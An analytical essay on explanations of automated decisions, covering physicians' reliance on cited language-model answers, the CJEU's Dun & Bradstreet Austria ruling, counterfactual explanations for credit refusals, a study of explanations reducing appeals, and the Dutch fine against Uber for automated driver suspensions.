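Expertise may provide some protection against automation bias. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) in which members of the public and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with several kinds of explanation, including text from language models. The public showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. Earlier studies also found that experts are sometimes less likely to follow wrong advice, though experience made no clear difference in other studies with clinicians.

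### Physicians and answers with citations

A common reply to these worries is that a language model can cite its sources, so the reader needn't trust its reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an answer from a language model that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer, then gave their final answer. The model's wrong answers were its own mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers.

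Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the published counts imply that the model was right in about 87.5% of the cases, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with it. In the 92 cases where the model was wrong, they were right 48 times before seeing its answer and 31 times (about 34%) afterwards.

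Their decisions depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the model.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Paying attention to the sources was sensible. On questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. An irrelevant citation was a useful warning, and physicians who saw one almost always kept their correct answers. The danger came from the minority of wrong answers that seemed well supported.

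The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so the table can't prove that apparent support caused the physicians to give in. Physicians already persuaded by the answer might have read the sources more generously, although they had been told to judge them separately. Nobody saw the same answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the overall benefit came from the citations.

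### When readers check the sources

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every source, but ordinary users rarely open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through to a source.

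In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers even though few people opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of credible websites explain part of this effect. Kim and colleagues had also vetted the sources for quality, so those who did click would find correct information. Commercial products don't offer that guarantee. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that found that popular search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support.

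Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open with a click. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty.

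| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The explanations reduced the number of people who read all the evidence. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, perhaps because most people still opened at least some of the documents. Some participants wrote that they had found mistakes in the software's logic by comparing an explanation with the evidence.

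These conditions favoured checking. The participants' only task was to assess claims, and the researchers told them the documents were reasonably reliable. In an early version, which had no time limit and asked only whether each claim was true, people often read the evidence and ignored the software. A caseworker with two minutes for each case and links that open in another window would probably check less.

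Even a reader who opens every source can check only claims that a document can settle. The doctor could learn from a guideline that a normal heart tracing doesn't rule out heart damage, and order the blood test without knowing about the note's influence. Checking the source would protect the patient even though the explanation was unfaithful. But neither a source nor any other explanation can settle a prediction, such as whether a borrower will default. A reader might confirm that missed payments often precede default, but the model's real reason for refusing the loan could still be missing from the explanation.

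## Explanations given to the person affected

A customer who has been refused usually reads the explanation after the decision, whereas clinicians and experimental volunteers read it before anyone acts on the software's output. The explanation therefore protects her only if it helps her get the decision changed or succeed next time. A phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract, and she spent more than five years trying to get an explanation she could use.

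### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman who was refused a phone contract because a credit assessment rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The credit agency that computed the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. That information indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment the phone operator had used.

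An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce it, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

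When the Vienna court asked for guidance, the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the woman's data, briefly and in plain language. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release, how it used them. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a description of every step, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

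The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of a calculation the agency never performed would not be enough. The judgment offers less on how she could detect such an account. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody was able to check it. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her personal data through her separate right to a copy of them, and that the agency must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the one it used. But she still has no way to test whether that explanation is true. An expert could test it with the formula, which the Court considered too hard for her to understand, so she may need both an explanation she can follow and the formula for an expert to check.

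The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal one. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still cannot get the information directly. A regulator who has the formula could run the person's data through it to check whether the explanation is true, but the Court did not say that regulators must do this.

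### When a credit score counts as the decision

The phone operator had refused the contract but may not have known how the agency computed the score. The agency knew, but could argue that it had not made the decision to refuse. If the law looked only at the final refusal, the duty to explain might have fallen on a company that could not explain the score.

The law firm Arthur Cox's note *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score is itself the decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it, so the agency has to explain how it calculated the score. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, according to the trade news site PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

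The agency's duty therefore depends on how its client uses the score. If a bank's staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence, the score may no longer count as the decision. An applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the staff did this.

### How counterfactual explanations work

The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data describes a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The company searches for a record that is as close as possible to the person's own but gets the desired output:

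x* = the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's record, x′ is an altered record, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered record is from y′, and d measures how much the altered record differs from the original. The search increases λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′.

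To compare a change in debt with a change in years at an address, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much people typically differ on that factor:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. If it is $5,000 for debt, owing $4,000 less counts as a change of 0.8.

One counterfactual reveals very little of the formula, which suits an agency with a trade secret to protect. A borrower can also learn something from it that she can't learn from Shapley values. In the earlier example, two lenders refuse anyone with 30 risk points or more, and an applicant with a late payment and high debt gets the same Shapley values from both. She would learn from a counterfactual that fixing one problem is enough to be approved by the first lender.

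But fixing either problem would be enough, so there are two true answers. Larger models allow many more. A lender whose model uses 20 factors can search 20 single changes and 190 pairs, and it can also vary the amounts for factors like debt and income. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

### What the lender's choice of answer hides

Suppose the lender sends only one explanation. Its model counts any debt above $10,000 as high, and the applicant owes $14,000, so paying off $4,000 is a change of 0.8. If most applicants have never paid late, the median absolute deviation for late payments is zero. The formula would then have to divide by zero to give a figure for removing the late payment, so the lender has to choose a scale. The search picks the debt if removing a late payment counts as a change of 1, but picks the late payment if it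 counts as 0.5.

A letter may correctly tell a rejected applicant that she would have been accepted if she had owed $4,000 less, and for some applicants that would be good advice. But if her record also shows a late payment because of a clerical error, she might spend a year paying off the debt when she could have had the record corrected within days.

A designer might sensibly program the search to prefer things that people can still change, and a past late payment isn't one of them. The letter then gives more useful advice but weaker grounds for a complaint, although Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to serve both purposes. In this case the lender could easily list both changes alongside the facts in her file, such as the date of the supposed late payment. With 20 factors, it could at least list every change that would have been enough on its own. The Court of Justice treats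 the right to check the data as separate from the right to an explanation, so a borrower who suspects an error should ask for both.

Even a complete list of counterfactuals does not explain why the lender's rule is acceptable. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to a decision need justifications as well as descriptions of how the system works. A recent arrival might learn that she would have got the loan with a two-year credit history. To argue that the rule is unfair, she would want to know why the lender chose two years and what evidence it has that people with shorter histories repay less often.

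### When the advice stops being true

A counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, but a different model may score the borrower's next application. Suppose she pays off $4,000 over a year and applies again with only the late payment on her file. The first lender's old model would give her 10 points and accept her. But if the lender has since retrained its model and the new one scores people as the second lender does, the late payment alone is worth 50 points and the lender refuses her again, even though its letter was accurate when it was sent.

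A lender could promise to honour its advice for, say, a year, even if its model changes in that time. It would then have to make some loans that its new model rates as too risky, so it would have a reason to limit the promise or avoid giving advice. Making those loans seems fair if the lender expects people to reorganise their finances around its advice.

The advice can also fail even if the model doesn't change. The debt counterfactual changes only her debt, but she has to get the $4,000 from somewhere. If she takes it from her savings and the model also counts savings, her score may not fall as much as the letter implied. Working longer hours or moving somewhere cheaper could change other factors in her file.

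Applicants cannot change some factors, such as their age. Suppose a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old woman but would have approved it if she were 30 or had half as much debt. Because she cannot change her age, a developer might exclude it when searching for changes that would reverse the decision. The letter would then mention only debt, and she would not learn that the lender would have accepted an older person with the same finances, which could be her best ground for a complaint. Developers can reasonably leave such factors out of the advice, but they should keep them in the reasons for the decision.

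### Explanations that reduce appeals

People who receive an explanation may also be less likely to contest the decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's announcement of the results, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that intention to appeal averaged 5.26 out of 7 among people who received no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

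Explanations also raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute much of these increases to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

Nothing in the announcement indicates that the study varied whether the ruling was correct, so its figures can't show whether explanations deter people with a good case as much as people with a bad one. Participants were also imagining the whole dispute, so unlike the family that never went to Portugal, they had no knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation. Someone who has really lost a case may respond differently, and stating an intention to appeal is very different from hiring a lawyer.

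The table uses invented numbers to show why the missing comparison matters. In this example, a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly.

| | Wrong rulings appealed | Right rulings appealed | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everybody | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise a wrong ruling | 80 of 100 | 320 of 900 | 400 |

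The reassuring explanation and the informative one each reduce appeals by 100. With the reassuring explanation, people leave ten more wrong rulings unchallenged, while with the informative one they take 30 more wrong rulings to a judge. A court that counted only appeals, or measured only trust, could not tell which kind of explanation it had.

Fewer appeals are a gain when people drop hopeless cases, because they save money and other people's appeals are heard sooner. The reassuring explanation deters nine hopeless appeals for every good one. Some people would accept that for parking fines, where a mistake does little harm, but few would for child custody. The trade-off also gets worse as the court's error rate rises, so a court would need to know how often its AI-assisted rulings are wrong before it could call the fall in appeals an improvement.

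Some people would value appeals for more than the errors they correct. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of why people should be able to contest a ruling. If being heard is part of being treated with dignity, an appeal can be worthwhile even if it fails. On this view, someone who gives up because of a plausible but false explanation has lost her chance to be heard, even if the ruling was right. She would have lost nothing if she had understood the true reasons and decided she had nothing to add.

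Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, finds that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well but neglect fairness, comprehension and procedural legitimacy. The Dublin experiment helps fill the gap on perceived legitimacy. It would be more useful if somebody repeated it with some rulings that contained a mistake participants could find.

### The burden on the person harmed

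Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, objected to relying on a right to explanation at all. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right, and that relying on it leaves the people harmed by a system to police that system. They also argued that an individual right is badly suited to harms that fall on groups.

The Austrian case supports the first part of the objection. The disputed contract was worth €120 a year, and hardly anyone would litigate for years over that amount. Many people never even ask. PPC Land reports that, in research by the Dutch data protection authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in when software makes a decision about them.

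The recent arrivals refused for their short credit histories could not detect the pattern from their own letters, and pooling the letters would help only a little. The refused applicants might notice that many of them had recently moved to the country, but they could not work out any group's refusal rate without the records of people the lender accepted. They would have reason for suspicion but would need a regulator or court to obtain those records.

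Defenders of explanation reply that many cases start with people asking about decisions that affect them. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to it in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped French drivers seek data about the automated decisions affecting their work. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, August 2026), traces the Dutch investigation to these efforts. The group now plans a class action for compensation. Uber has since stopped the practices the regulator objected to, so drivers who never asked for anything may have benefited too.

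The Uber case is a good answer to the worry about burden, although it took two organisations and about six years. The drivers also had advantages that people refused loans lack. They knew they had lost income, and they worked through the same platform. Their complaint was that software had made the decisions alone, so nobody had to compare error rates between groups to support it. The case is therefore a much weaker answer to the worry about discrimination. Edwards and Veale favoured measures such as impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on a victim coming forward.

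### Explanation and human review in the Uber case

The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended drivers flagged for possible fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours. It had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority found, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the summary on the European Data Protection Board's page *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber breached Article 22 of the GDPR by making fully automated decisions and Article 13 by giving drivers too little information about them.

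Better explanations could have fixed the drivers' lack of information, but not the lack of human involvement. Suppose Uber had told a driver exactly what his rating was, what the limit was and how the software had calculated both. He would have been well informed, but software would still have cut off his income with no human involved. Conversely, a manager could have reviewed every case carefully while the drivers knew nothing about the system that had reported them.

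Uber's 2026 fine was more than 80 times the €10 million it was fined in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. This difference does not establish that regulators care much more about human review, because the published summary of the 2026 decision does not divide the fine between the two breaches, as PPC Land notes, and the authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover.

Uber disputes the decision. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways for drivers to challenge a suspension. The company also says it never automated permanent removals, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber does not seem to deny that temporary suspensions were automated, so the appeal may partly concern whether a short loss of income is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Mills & Reeve's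 *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note from November, confirms that Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The timing of a review matters as much as its quality. If a human reviews a suspension only after the driver complains, the driver earns nothing through the app while he waits, however clear the explanation he was given. Reviewing the case before suspending him would prevent that loss, but it could also give a dishonest driver more time to overcharge passengers. Uber might reasonably suspend a driver immediately over a serious and well-supported suspicion of fraud, but a low rating that has built up over months seems less urgent.

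Routine approval by a human is unlikely to satisfy Article 22, according to an article in the National Law Review. The experiments with clinicians also suggest that giving reviewers an explanation will not reliably help them catch mistakes. Reviewers may do better with evidence that the software never had. If Uber tells a driver which trip looked like an unnecessary detour, he can reply that the police had closed the road, and a reviewer can check. The explanation is useful because the driver can supply this evidence and someone with the power to restore his account will read his reply.

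UK law is now more permissive than EU law about automated decisions, but Mills & Reeve explain that a company relying on its legitimate interests must still inform people and offer them a way to obtain human review. The EU may loosen its own rule. PPC Land reports that a Commission proposal from November 2025 would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions and let a company leave a decision to software alone even where a human could have made it. Drivers in a similar case might then have to rely more on explanations and complaints after losing their income.
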